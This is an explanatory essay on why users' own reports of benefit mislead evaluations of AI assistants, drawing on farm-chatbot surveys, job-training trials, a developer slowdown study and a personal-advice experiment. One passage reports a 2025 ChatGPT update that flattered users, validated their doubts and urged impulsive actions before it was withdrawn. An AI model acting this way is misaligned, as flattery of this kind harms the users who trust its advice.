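# Why user-reported benefit can mislead evaluations of deployed AI assistants

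## What a report of benefit says and what it leaves out

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Firms, governments and charities now offer them to office workers, students, patients and farmers, and those who pay for them will want to know whether they help their users. The cheapest way to find out is to ask the users. Their answers tend to be favourable but are hard to interpret, because a person who says a tool helped is comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, which nobody observed. Evaluators of job training and farming advice faced this problem decades before chatbots existed, and they developed many of the methods for dealing with it.

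Farmer.Chat is a chatbot that the non-profit organisation Digital Green built for small farmers. For 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), interviewers phoned 450 of its Kenyan users in July and August 2025, and 78% said that their latest season had been "much better" because of the chatbot's advice. Such figures soon reach the public as evidence of impact. For example, Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users*, a news story about the chatbot's growth in India, cites an outside evaluation in which 91% of users reported more confidence in their farming decisions. But a government that is thinking of paying for the chatbot can learn from the 78% only that about 350 farmers gave this answer on the phone, because nobody weighed their maize.

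### Liking, benefit, outcome and welfare

Suppose a maize farmer asks the chatbot when to spread fertiliser. Her *satisfaction* is how much she likes the chatbot or one of its answers, regardless of the results. 60 Decibels gauged satisfaction with the Net Promoter Score, a common measure of customer loyalty. Users rate how likely they are to recommend the product from 0 to 10, and the analyst subtracts the percentage who answer 0 to 6 from the percentage who answer 9 or 10. Farmer.Chat scored 67 − 4 = 63. The farmer's *user-reported benefit* is her own statement that the chatbot helped her, or by how much. The 78% figure is user-reported benefit. A *measured outcome* is a result that someone records without asking her to judge the chatbot, such as the weight of her harvest. Her *welfare* is how well her life goes overall, and income, health and felt well-being are partial measures of it.

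A farmer's satisfaction, harvest and income need not rise together. She may enjoy quick, courteous answers that change nothing in her field. Good advice may also increase her harvest but leave her poorer because the extra fertiliser cost more than the extra maize sold for. Evaluators do not always distinguish between these outcomes. 60 Decibels counts a farmer as a "meaningful user" if she rates the chatbot 9 or 10, finds that it met most or all of her needs, and reports a much better season because of it. The firm describes this index as a predictive indicator of impact. In its evaluation, 61% of the farmers qualified, but a farmer can meet all three conditions without harvesting more maize.

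### The harvest that nobody sees

A 32-year-old farmer said in an interview that his beans had yielded one sack before he found Farmer.Chat and two sacks last season, after he manured the soil and checked its acidity. He was comparing two seasons, and the second may have had better rain. The chatbot's benefit is the difference between what he harvested last season and what he would have harvested that same season without it.

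Statisticians write these two quantities as potential outcomes. Y(1) is a farmer's harvest in a given season with the chatbot, and Y(0) is the same farmer's harvest in the same season without it. The *treatment effect* is Y(1) − Y(0). For a farmer who has the chatbot, Y(0) is the *counterfactual*, which nobody can observe because the farmer lives through the season only once. Kenyan farmers who lack the chatbot still have neighbours, radio and agricultural extension (services that advise farmers in person or by phone), so Y(0) is rarely the harvest of a farmer with no advice at all. Some researchers deliberately give the comparison group another form of help, and such a group is called an *active control*.

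Average effects are easier to measure than individual ones. In a *randomised controlled trial* (RCT), researchers decide by chance who gets the tool. Chance assignment doesn't depend on soil, schooling or ambition, so the two groups differ on average only in the tool, and the harvest of the group without it can stand in for the missing Y(0) of the other. Economists are now running such a trial on Farmer.Chat. Abate (2025), in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, registered a plan to divide 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya, into four groups of 150, which receive the chatbot, a motivational video, both or neither. The trial runs to March 2027 with 3,000 planned observations, and its outcomes include farm practices, productivity, income and consumption. The researchers assign whole villages because farmers share advice. In 60 Decibels' survey, 79% of users had passed on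 the chatbot's advice within the previous 30 days, and the harvest of a control farmer who hears that advice can no longer stand in for Y(0).

Some people who receive an app will never open it. Researchers usually keep them in the analysis and compare everyone offered the app with everyone not offered it. This *intention-to-treat* comparison keeps the groups as the lottery assigned them. Farmers who open the app are probably keener than those who ignore it, so an analyst who dropped the others would mistake the effect of keenness for an effect of the app. But including people who never use the app dilutes the measured effect. If half of the farmers offered the app use it and gain 4%, while the rest gain nothing, the intention-to-treat effect is 2%.

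The *standard deviation* (SD) measures how widely individual values spread around their average. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true average in 95 out of 100 repeated samples. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports both for 139 ChatGPT users, whose satisfaction averaged 3.78 on a five-point scale, with an SD of 1.10 and an interval from 3.60 to 3.97. Dividing 1.10 by the square root of 139 gives 0.09, and the interval extends about twice that far on either side of the average. More respondents would have narrowed the interval but not shrunk the SD, because users really do disagree. Nor would they have made the sample more representative if they came from the same places. Awan and colleagues recruited mainly on technology forums and through professional networks, so even a million answers from those places would give a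 precise estimate only for the people there.

Measured outcomes can fail to reveal small gains, which partly explains why deployers rely on surveys. Suppose, with invented numbers, that maize harvests average 1,000 kg with a standard deviation (SD) of 500 kg, and that a chatbot adds 20 kg, or 0.04 SD. Even if the farmers were independent, a trial with 1,500 in each of two groups would estimate that effect only to within about 36 kg either way, so it could not distinguish the gain from zero.

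### Asking for an effect and asking for a state

Users can report an *effect* or a *state*, and most of the trouble lies with reports of effects. An interviewer can ask a farmer for an effect ("How much did the chatbot help you?") or for a state ("How many kilograms did you harvest?" or "How satisfied are you with your life?"). The last question is about her welfare rather than her satisfaction with the tool. To report an effect, she must estimate Y(1) − Y(0) herself, which requires imagining Y(0), her outcome without the chatbot. To report a state, she only says what happened, and the researcher calculates the difference between randomised groups. Because she doesn't judge the chatbot when she reports her harvest, the remembered figure counts as a measured outcome in the sense above, though a rough one.

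OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) includes answers to an effect question from a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 firms. Users of the company's business product said AI saved them 40 to 60 minutes per active day. The corresponding state question would be how long a given job took, asked of all workers after a lottery had given the product to some of them and not to others.

Answers to state questions, such as how much a farmer harvested, also contain errors, because farmers forget, round up and boast. Suppose the true harvests are 1,000 kg in the control group and 1,020 kg in the group with the chatbot, and every farmer overstates by 50 kg. The researcher records 1,050 and 1,070, and the difference is still 20 kg. If everyone overstates by 5% instead, the recorded harvests are 1,050 and 1,071, and the gain is still 2%. Memory errors that are too high as often as too low leave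 the average difference unchanged but widen the confidence interval.

Errors that the treatment causes do not cancel. If farmers with the chatbot feel that they owe its makers a good result, and overstate their harvest by 30 kg more than the common 50, the researcher records 1,100 against 1,050 and reports an effect of 50 kg when the true effect is 20. If the chatbot teaches farmers to keep better records, that also biases the estimate, either upward or downward. The initial lottery doesn't protect a trial against *differential attrition* either, in which the two groups lose different numbers or different kinds of people before anyone measures the outcome. Still, a researcher who compares states has to worry only about errors that differ between the groups, whereas with an effect question every error goes straight into the answer.

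### What a reported gain contains

The average answer to an effect question has five parts:

average reported benefit = true effect + error about the counterfactual + demand effect + novelty effect + selection of who answers

Let Y(1) be the farmer's harvest with the chatbot, Y(0) the harvest she would have had without it, and G her guess at Y(0). The gain she perceives is Y(1) − G, which equals [Y(1) − Y(0)] + [Y(0) − G], the true effect plus the amount by which her guess falls short of Y(0). *Are Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2021) compares participants' judgements of this kind with experimental results for three American employment programmes. The *demand effect* is the change in her answer caused by what she thinks the researcher wants. The *novelty effect* is the part of her reported gain that exists because the tool is new, and it fades with familiarity.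 Selection matters because the analyst averages the reports of the people who answered, which may differ from those that everyone with the tool would have given. One source of selection is *attrition*, the loss of participants or answers before measurement.

An invented example shows how the parts add up. A group of farmers would have harvested 1,000 kg each without a chatbot and harvest 1,020 kg with it, a true effect of 2%. Looking back, they guess that they would have managed only 920 kg, so they perceive a gain of 100 kg, of which 80 kg is error about the counterfactual. Politeness towards the interviewer adds 40 kg and the charm of a new tool 20 kg. If every farmer answered, the average report would be 160 kg. But contented farmers are likelier to pick up the phone, and among those who do, the average is 200 kg. In points of the 1,000 kg harvest:

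20 = 2 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 4

The evaluator sees only the 20, not the true effect and the errors that add up to it. A true effect of 20 with all four errors at zero would have produced the same survey result, and so would a true effect of −5 with larger errors. A bigger survey of the same kind would only estimate the 20 more precisely. 60 Decibels reports a margin of error of about 4% for its Kenyan survey, which covers random sampling error. The response rate was 19%, and the margin does not account for how the people who didn't respond would have answered.

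Any of the terms can be negative. In a drought year, a farmer who compares her harvest with last year's will overestimate what she would have harvested without the chatbot, and may blame it for losses the drought caused. Workers who expect their employer to respond to saved time with extra tasks have a reason to report less of it. People may find an unfamiliar tool irritating before they come to like it, and sometimes angry users are the ones who respond. With a true effect of 6 points, a counterfactual error of −10 and no other errors, users would report that a useful assistant had left them 4 points worse off. The sum is also a simplification, since the terms can affect one another. For example, enthusiasm for a new tool may lead someone to remember life before it as worse than it was.

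The true effect also depends on when it is measured. Manure requires money and labour up front and may pay back over several harvests, so the same advice can lead to a loss in the first season and a gain in the third. Among the 137 farmers in 60 Decibels' survey who had applied none of the chatbot's advice in the previous 30 days, 71% said that they planned to do so later; for them, much of any effect was still to come. Novelty can also make an effect temporary. If a farmer weeds more carefully for one season because the app has renewed her interest, the extra maize is part of the true effect for that season but will be missing from the next.

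### Ladders of evidence

Evaluators have long ranked evidence of a programme's effects by how far those effects extend beyond the classroom or meeting hall into people's lives. Donald Kirkpatrick proposed four levels for evaluating staff training in 1959 and 1960. Claude Bennett, an evaluation specialist at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), used several of Kirkpatrick's elements in a seven-level hierarchy for extension programmes. He published it in the Journal of Extension (1975) and at greater length in USDA's *Analyzing Impacts of Extension Programs* (1976).

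| Kirkpatrick's levels | Bennett's levels | Example for a farm chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| | 1. Inputs | Staff time and money spent |
| | 2. Activities | Training sessions held |
| | 3. People involvement | Number and kind of users |
| 1. Reactions | 4. Reactions | Would you recommend it? |
| 2. Learning | 5. Change of knowledge, attitudes, skills or aspirations | Score on a test of recognising pests |
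| 3. Behaviour | 6. Practice change | Fertiliser spread at the right time |
| 4. Results | 7. End results | Harvest and income |

Bennett held that evidence of impact gets stronger towards the top of his hierarchy but also costs more to collect. American companies mostly collected the cheaper kinds. According to industry figures for 1994 to 1996 cited in *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 1998), employers collected reactions for over 90% of courses, tested learning in about a third, looked at behaviour on the job in about a tenth, and almost never measured results.

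Evidence at a high level of Bennett's hierarchy is not necessarily good evidence. At each level he separated "hard" data from "soft". For example, asking workshop participants how confident they are of recognising potassium deficiency in wheat gives soft evidence of the skill, while having them pick out the deficient plants gives hard evidence. Farmers' opinions of their season with Farmer.Chat concern the seventh level, end results, but they are the kind of casual perceptions of change that Bennett gives as examples of soft data at that level. He also warned that participants who know about an evaluation may "speak or act as they think they are expected to". Because a harvest can increase for reasons unrelated to the programme, he ranked the field experiment with a randomly chosen control group first among study designs.

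60 Decibels also tried to measure something harder, which was whether farmers changed their practices. Interviewers who had not seen the chatbot's replies reminded farmers of their own recent queries and asked what they had done as a result. Analysts then compared the farmers' answers with the chatbot's advice. Of all the farmers, 49% described an action or decision that matched the advice wholly or in part. This is better evidence than a general verdict, because a farmer who only wanted to be agreeable would have had to remember the advice. There was still no comparison group, and some of these farmers would have done the same things without the advice, such as spraying their vegetables in the morning.

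Bennett allowed a measure that is easy to collect from a low rung to stand in for a harder one higher up, provided that earlier research had established the link between them. Alliger and colleagues tested that link for reactions to training by pooling 111 correlations from 34 studies. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) Trainees' reactions of all kinds correlated 0.08 with what they had learned by the end of the course. Liking the course correlated 0.02 with learning, while judging it useful correlated 0.26. Judged usefulness also correlated more strongly with later performance on the job, at 0.18 compared with 0.07 for liking.

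That last figure rests on only three correlations, but tests of knowledge taken straight after the course predicted job performance less well, with a correlation of 0.11. Alliger and colleagues suggest that trainees asked about usefulness take into account whether their workplace will let them apply what they have learned, which an exam can't measure. How much trainees like a course seems to depend largely on the teaching. In *A review and meta-analysis of the nomological network of trainee reactions* (2008), the instructor's style was the best predictor of reactions, with a correlation of 0.66. In *Training Theory Program Design and Evaluation* (2024), the occupational psychologists' society SIOP still describes the four levels as weakly correlated, but holds that each provides information the others do not.

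These correlations measure only whether trainees who praised a course more also learned more. If every trainee overstated the benefit by the same large amount, reported and real benefit would be perfectly correlated, but the average report would still be badly wrong. The training literature is therefore good reason not to use liking as a measure of learning, but it cannot show how far off an average claim by an assistant's users is, such as 40 minutes saved per day.

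### How developers rate assistants today

Much of the routine evidence on deployed assistants consists of users' reactions. Users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, give an app a star rating, choose between two answers side by side, or fill in a satisfaction survey. Agricultural projects favour the Net Promoter Score. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) reports a score of about 60, from a study of 800 farmers, for AI advice services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Such ratings depend heavily on users' prior experience. Awan and colleagues found that people whose first AI assistant was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5, while those who had switched from another assistant rated it 2.82. The second group may also be pickier, but the gap exceeds one standard deviation, and both groups were rating the same product.

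Developers do use random assignment, but the outcome they measure is often how much users like the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that before launching a new version of ChatGPT, the company runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users while others keep the old one. It then compares thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. In April 2025, one update passed this test because the users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company's first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the failure to too much weight on short-term feedback.

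## Guessing what would have happened without the assistant

OpenAI could have asked its test users whether the new version had helped them, instead of whether they liked it. That question is closer to what a deployer wants to know, but it is harder to answer. If someone says that an assistant saved her an hour on a report, the hour is her guess at how long the report would have taken her alone, minus her guess at how long she spent on it. Researchers have checked such guesses against randomised trials, first in job training and small business, and more recently in work with AI.

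### Job trainees as judges of their training

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) programme was the main US federal training scheme for poor people from 1982 to 1998. In the late 1980s, evaluators tested it at 16 local offices by assigning 20,601 applicants by lottery, usually two-thirds to the programme and one-third to a control group. About 18 months later, interviewers asked participants whether they thought the programme had helped them find work or do their job better. *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2005) compared their answers with the programme's effects as estimated from the experiment.

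A trial measures average effects, so they needed a way to tell who had gained more and who less. One method used subgroups. In simplified form, they estimated

earnings = a + bD + cX + d(D × X) + error

where D is 1 for people whom the lottery put in the programme and 0 for the control group, and X is a characteristic from before the lottery, such as having finished school. The effect is b for people with X = 0 and b + d for people with X = 1. If, to invent some numbers, b is $300 and d is $600, then early school-leavers gained $300 on average and the others $900. Participants who know their own gains should say yes more often if they finished school.

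The other method compared people by rank. It assumes that someone who out-earned 75% of the programme group would also have out-earned 75% of the control group, had she been in it. Her estimated gain is the difference between the two groups' earnings at that rank. This gives an estimate for each person, but the lottery does not guarantee that people would have kept their ranks.

Neither method produced a consistent relation between verdicts and effects. Conference slides that Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2012) presented under the same title give these figures for the four main groups:

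| Group | Said the programme helped | Effect on earnings over 18 months | Effect on having any job in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult men | 63% | +$538 | +3 points |
| Adult women | 65% | +$751 | +3 points |
| Young men | 67% | −$777 | +1 point |
| Young women | 72% | −$45 | +4 points |

The young men had the worst results, yet they were more likely than the adults to say the programme had helped. Four groups are too few to prove anything, and only the adult women's earnings effect has a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. But finer subgroups also showed little relation between reported benefit and the programme's estimated effect. Smith and colleagues ran 64 regressions across different outcomes, groups and sets of characteristics. Seven showed a relation significant at the 10% level, about as many as chance would produce, and four of those seven were negative.

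The rank method gave mixed results. Estimated gains and favourable verdicts correlated at 0.77 among adult women, which looks like real insight, but at 0.08 among adult men, −0.45 among young men and −0.42 among young women. People who had earned nothing in the 18 months were at the bottom of the earnings ranking, yet more than half of them said the programme had helped them get a job or do it better. Smith and colleagues suggest that these people were thinking of jobs they still hoped to get.

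### What the verdicts did follow

Participants were more likely to say that the programme had helped if they had received a subsidised job or classroom training in an occupation, the most expensive services. Help with job search, the cheapest service, had a weaker effect on their answers. People who earned more after the programme were also more likely to say that it had helped, especially adults, as were people whose earnings had risen since before it.

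Smith and colleagues conclude that participants behave like "lay scientists". They try to estimate the programme's effect, but working out what would have happened without it is difficult, so they rely on easier judgements. A *lay theorist* reasons that a long and costly programme must have done more than a short one. A *lay empiricist* looks at how well things are going now, or at how much they have improved. An assistant's users might do the same, by taking a long, detailed answer as a sign of a large benefit or crediting the assistant for a good year.

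Comparing before and after can mislead because people often seek help when things are unusually bad. Workers tend to enter training after a drop in earnings, and much of their later recovery would have happened anyway. Economists call this pattern Ashenfelter's dip. Suppose a woman who normally earns $1,000 a month drops to $400, enrols in a course and is back at $1,000 a year later. She sees a gain of $600 even if the course did nothing. An office worker who first tries an assistant in an unusually busy month could similarly credit it with time savings that came from the workload returning to normal.

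People can remember an improvement that never happened. The slides cite a 1984 experiment in which Conway and Ross randomly assigned people to an ineffective course in study methods. Participants reported that the course had helped them, and in hindsight they rated their earlier ability lower than they had at the time.

Participants in the JTPA study may have known exactly what the programme did for them but cared about things that the earnings records miss, such as pleasant classes, better working conditions or prospects several years away. Smith and colleagues also warn that their estimates of individual gains are imprecise. If the programme helped everyone about equally, even perfectly informed participants' verdicts could not have tracked differences in its effect. And for people who would otherwise have had no job, current earnings really are the gain. The JTPA data therefore don't prove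 that participants were ignorant of their gains, but they do show that an evaluator cannot use a yes-or-no answer of this kind to identify which participants earned more because of a programme.

### Winners who imagined losing

The JTPA interviewers asked participants to judge the program and left them to work out the counterfactual for themselves. In *Can business owners form accurate counterfactuals?* (2016), McKenzie asked for the counterfactual directly. His respondents had entered a business plan competition in Nigeria whose winners received an average of $50,000 each. According to the registration of a follow-up study, *Long-term impacts of winning a Business Plan Competition* (2023), 729 of the first year's winners were chosen at random, so the entrants who lost that draw can serve as a control group.

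McKenzie asked winners, three years after they applied for the grant, to imagine that they had lost, and losers to imagine that they had won. Each estimated their percentage chance of running a firm in that case, and the number of workers and monthly sales they would have. Winners underestimated both their chances of running a firm without the grant and the size it would have reached. In the notation of the previous section, their guess G was below Y(0), so they overestimated how much the grant had helped them.

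Losers estimated about correctly how much winning the grant would have raised their chances of running a firm. McKenzie points out that this effect was close to its upper limit, so a guess near 100% could not be far off. But the losers greatly overestimated how large their firms would have become. Gratitude cannot explain this overestimate, because they had received nothing. McKenzie concludes in the World Bank's *What's New in Measuring Subjective Expectations?* that such beliefs cannot replace a control group where businesses are changing rapidly. A growing firm's past is little help in estimating where it would be today without the grant.

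McKenzie's results also show that the answers failed to identify which groups of owners gained most, which rules out using such reports to rank users. Subtracting a constant amount to correct for exaggeration wouldn't work either, because evidence from Nairobi, discussed below, shows that the exaggeration varies.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known study comparing people's beliefs about how AI affects their work with measurements of the effect. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided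 whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts were no more accurate. Economists predicted a 39% saving, and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

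METR measured the slowdown only in experts who knew their code very well and were using early-2025 tools, and it started another experiment with newer tools later that year. The gap between what these 16 people believed and what happened to them is still useful. Suppose that a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI and took 119 with it. If a programmer remembers the 119 minutes correctly and believes that AI saved 20%, she must think the task would otherwise have taken 149 minutes (119 is 80% of 149), which is about 50% longer than it would really have taken.

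The programmers wrote down how long they had worked on each task, and Becker and colleagues compared the tasks done with AI to those done without. These records showed a slowdown, but when asked about AI's effect, the same programmers reported a speedup. They were good at judging which tasks would be long, with a correlation between forecast and actual times of 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. But no programmer did the same task both ways, and it is hard to keep a running average in one's head over dozens of tasks of different lengths. *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Philipp Burckhardt, one of the 16 programmers, wrote after the result was published that AI might have helped less than expected or even got in the way, but that he still liked to believe it had done no harm.

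### Forecasts for tasks of a few minutes

Two studies with far more participants examine small tasks, such as naming an Olympic medallist, finding a spelling mistake or summarising a short text. Largely the same team ran both studies, with US adults and the chatbot GPT-4o. One sample predicted how long the tasks would take alone and with AI. Another sample did the tasks, with each person randomly assigned to work alone or with AI, while a hidden timer ran.

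In the smaller study, with 1,237 participants, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that people expected AI to save 68.5 seconds per task, but it saved no significant amount of time overall. The largest failure was on a logic puzzle that people expected to finish more than two minutes faster with AI. They took almost two minutes longer because the chatbot's long answers were hard to follow. When other participants imagined help from a highly intelligent person instead of an AI, they expected to save only 17 seconds.

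The larger study comprises three experiments with 2,691 participants. In the one that repeated this design, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found a predicted saving of 55.7 seconds and an actual saving of 7.5, which was not clearly different from zero. On the easier version of each task, AI users were 10 seconds slower on average. People predicted 99 seconds for working alone and 43.3 with AI, and the timer showed 93.7 and 86.2. The predicted saving therefore splits into three parts, in seconds:

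55.7 = 7.5 (true saving) + 5.3 (error about working alone) + 42.9 (error about working with AI)

Almost all of the error is in the estimates of time *with* AI. These people knew quite well how long they would need alone, but they left out much of the time it takes to write a request and read the reply. The previous section assumed that a user knows her outcome with the tool, which is reasonable for a farmer who has counted her sacks. But people don't count minutes that way, so a user who reports time saved may be guessing both how long she took with the tool and how long she would have taken without it.

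These are mostly predictions, whereas users report benefit after use, when experience might have corrected the error. Yu and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 592 people to do two tasks either with AI or alone, then letting them choose how to do two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster, although people who chose AI took about 7 seconds longer. One short session cannot show the effect of months of use, but METR's programmers had spent many hours with the tools and their estimate barely changed, from 24% to 20%.

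### Less effort and less time

People may say that an assistant saved them time when it saved them effort instead. In both studies, participants rated each task on mental demand, hurry, success, hard work and stress, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into one score on a seven-point scale. In the smaller study, AI lowered this score by 0.61 points. The larger study's results seem to conflict with this, because in two of its three experiments AI users reported slightly more effort than people who worked alone.

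In those two experiments, people decided for themselves whether to use AI. In the remaining one, chance decided, and AI lowered effort by 0.62 points, almost exactly as in the smaller study. The average scores from the experiment with assigned use and from the first of those with free choice were:

| | Worked alone | Used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance decided | 2.36 | 1.74 |
| Participants decided | 1.99 | 2.11 |

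The most likely explanation is selection. People who find a task easy do it alone, which lowers the average for working alone from 2.36 to 1.99, while people who find it hard use the chatbot, which raises the AI average from 1.74 to 2.11. Some participants also used the chatbot only to check their own answers, which adds work. Random assignment removes the selection, so the better estimate is that AI did make these small tasks feel easier.

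A manager who hears that AI makes work feel easier can't conclude that the work takes less time. In Yu and colleagues' study of 1,237 people, AI significantly reduced effort on 15 of the 24 tasks, but time on only three. Time and effort had a correlation of 0.26, so differences in one accounted for only about 7% of the differences in the other.

It is less certain that users draw that conclusion. The researchers suggest that people confuse saved effort with saved time, but neither study tested this directly. The people who predicted times were mostly not the people who felt the effort. In the experiment on earlier use, working with AI made people more confident that AI was faster, but did not significantly change their beliefs about effort. If the belief about time came from the belief about effort, one would expect both to change. At METR, some programmers said that AI made their work less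 tiring, and most kept using Cursor, but Becker and colleagues say it is unclear whether they were trading speed for ease. A proper test would record felt effort, actual time and estimated time for the same people, and check whether those who found a task easier underestimated its length more. Easier work is a benefit even if it saves no time, and deployers who want to measure it can ask users about effort.

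### Few programmers, small tasks, old models

METR's small sample makes the size of the slowdown very uncertain. Even if the true slowdown were 2%, at the low end of the interval, the programmers' remembered saving of 20% would be off by 22 points. The sample is a bigger problem for generalising the result. Becker and colleagues say that AI may well speed up small new projects or work on unfamiliar code. Other programmers may also judge their own speed better than these 16 did.

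The tasks in the 2026 studies were simple, which limited the time AI could save. Participants in the larger study took 49 seconds on average to write their requests, so a chatbot could hardly speed up a job that takes one minute without it. On the harder tasks of the smaller study, AI saved 26 seconds, but people overestimated the saving there too. No task took more than about five minutes, so the studies provide little evidence about jobs that would take a person all day. They also compare group averages, so they don't measure how wrong any one person was. METR's trial is stronger on this point because the same 16 people estimated the time saved both before and after doing the work.

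Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o are old models, and newer ones can turn a slowdown into a large speedup. Users who report a speedup will then be right that the assistant helped, but they will misjudge how much unless they update their beliefs as the tools improve. Even people who benefit a great deal can overstate the benefit, as the winners of the Nigerian grants did.

### Asking about a hundred other people

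Narrower questions may reduce the error. Smith and colleagues compared participants' verdicts with measured effects in three American trials and found a modest positive relation in one, a Connecticut welfare reform called Jobs First. Its interviewers asked whether people had gone to work sooner because of a time limit on their benefits, which is a narrower question than whether a programme "helped". Smith and colleagues suspect that the wording made the difference, but the people and the programme also differed, and three trials is a small sample.

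They also proposed two new kinds of question. In one, participants estimate the percentage chance that they would have a job today if they had never joined. In the other, participants imagine 100 similar people who won a place in a programme that was then unexpectedly cancelled, and estimate how many of the 100 are now working full-time.

*A Firm of One's Own* (Brudevold-Newman, Honorati and colleagues, 2023) compared participants' estimates of a programme's effects with the measured effects. The researchers randomly assigned 905 young women in Nairobi to a programme that helped them open a salon or food cart, a cash grant of about $239, or a control group. In the second year, the business programme had raised the share of women who worked for themselves by 11.2 percentage points. The researchers asked its participants how many of 100 similar women who had got a place were running a business,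 and how many of 100 who had not. Their two answers differed by 12.3 points on average. Women who had received the grant estimated its effect at 10.6 points, compared with a measured effect of 12.3. Estimates of the effects on paid work were also within about two points of the measured ones.

The women's estimates about their own lives were badly wrong. Those in the business programme put their chance of being self-employed without it at 39.9% on average, but only 24.3% of the control group were self-employed. Since 36.1% of the programme group were self-employed, an evaluator who trusted the women's estimates would have concluded that the programme had *reduced* self-employment by 3.8 points. Brudevold-Newman and colleagues attribute the error to hindsight bias, saying that participants who had become businesswomen found it hard to imagine that they might not have. McKenzie's winners erred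 in the opposite direction, so no standard discount would correct both errors.

The questions about 100 women work better partly because they don't depend on how the participant sees herself. Asking about both groups also helps. A woman who overestimates how common self-employment is will do so in both answers, so the error cancels, as it does when the states of randomised groups are compared. But here both numbers are one woman's estimates, so the result is her belief about an average effect, and it cannot identify the women who gained most.

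An evaluator of Farmer.Chat could ask users how many of 100 farmers like them harvested more than ten bags of maize with the chatbot, and how many without it. The answers would be useful only if users had some way of knowing these numbers. Women in Nairobi can see which of their neighbours have opened a food stall, and farmers can see their neighbours' fields, but office workers rarely know how long a colleague took to write a report.

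## Satisfaction now and welfare later

People find it hard to imagine life without a tool, but they have little trouble saying how they feel at the moment. A student can report correctly that she enjoyed a lesson, and a patient that his chest feels less tight. An evaluator who treats such a report as evidence of benefit can still go wrong, because much of the benefit or harm may arrive after the person has answered. Over time, an assistant's effect on someone's welfare adds up like this:

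total effect = effect during the conversation + effect in the following weeks + effect in the following years

A rating at the end of a conversation covers only the conversation. It is still a good guide to the conversation's total effect on the user if the later effects are small, or if conversations that feel good also tend to turn out well. Deployers who rely on ratings assume that at least one of these conditions holds. Researchers have tested this assumption for personal advice, teaching and flattery.

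### Advice on a problem, chat about a hobby

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, with 2,302 adults who broadly represented the British population. In July 2025, participants chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

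Eight of the conditions differed only in the chatbot's instructions. They covered every combination of three choices: whether to stress safety, whether to ask for concrete steps or general advice, and whether to include the participant's personal details. In the ninth condition, people talked with the chatbot about a hobby or interest instead of a problem. Everyone filled in questionnaires on mood and well-being just before and after the conversation, and about 95% did so again two to three weeks later.

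At the follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot also made suggestions to people who had discussed a hobby, in about two of every five exchanges, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed its advice. Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

The well-being scores don't support the claim that the advice is valuable, though a deployer could present these numbers as proof of it. Luettgau and colleagues combined 90 questionnaire items, about subjects such as anxiety, physical symptoms, work and social life, into one score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower, relative to their starting scores, than people who had discussed a hobby. Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation close to 1, so the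 difference was small. By the follow-up it had shrunk to 0.02 points, with a 95% interval from 0.07 below the hobby group to 0.04 above it.

The comparison group had just spent 20 minutes chatting with GPT-4o about their hobbies, which Luettgau and colleagues think briefly lifted their well-being. Because every group used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether talking to GPT-4o about a problem is better or worse than not talking to it at all. It does show that advice on a problem improved well-being no more than a chat about hobbies.

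The participants' own ratings would not have revealed this. Straight after the conversation, they rated how concrete, safe, surprising and valuable the advice was, and how firmly they intended to follow it. Intention and surprise predicted who later followed the advice. After accounting for these two, the value rating did not detectably improve the prediction. At the follow-up, participants also answered "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?", and the average answer was about the same whether they had discussed a problem or a hobby.

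Without the hobby group, the researchers would have had what looked like strong evidence that the advice worked. Three-quarters of users followed it. On a five-point scale, followers rated the advice about one point higher than non-followers did for making them feel better, and their well-being also improved more, by 0.11 points. But people who followed suggestions about their hobbies gave equally favourable answers, and their well-being exceeded that of the non-followers by 0.17 points. Perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives both follow advice and feel better for other reasons. Some may also say yes to whatever a researcher asks.

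The well-being score also consists of self-reports. But these reports describe a state, such as how anxious someone had felt, and the researchers compared them between randomised groups, so errors common to both groups cancel out.

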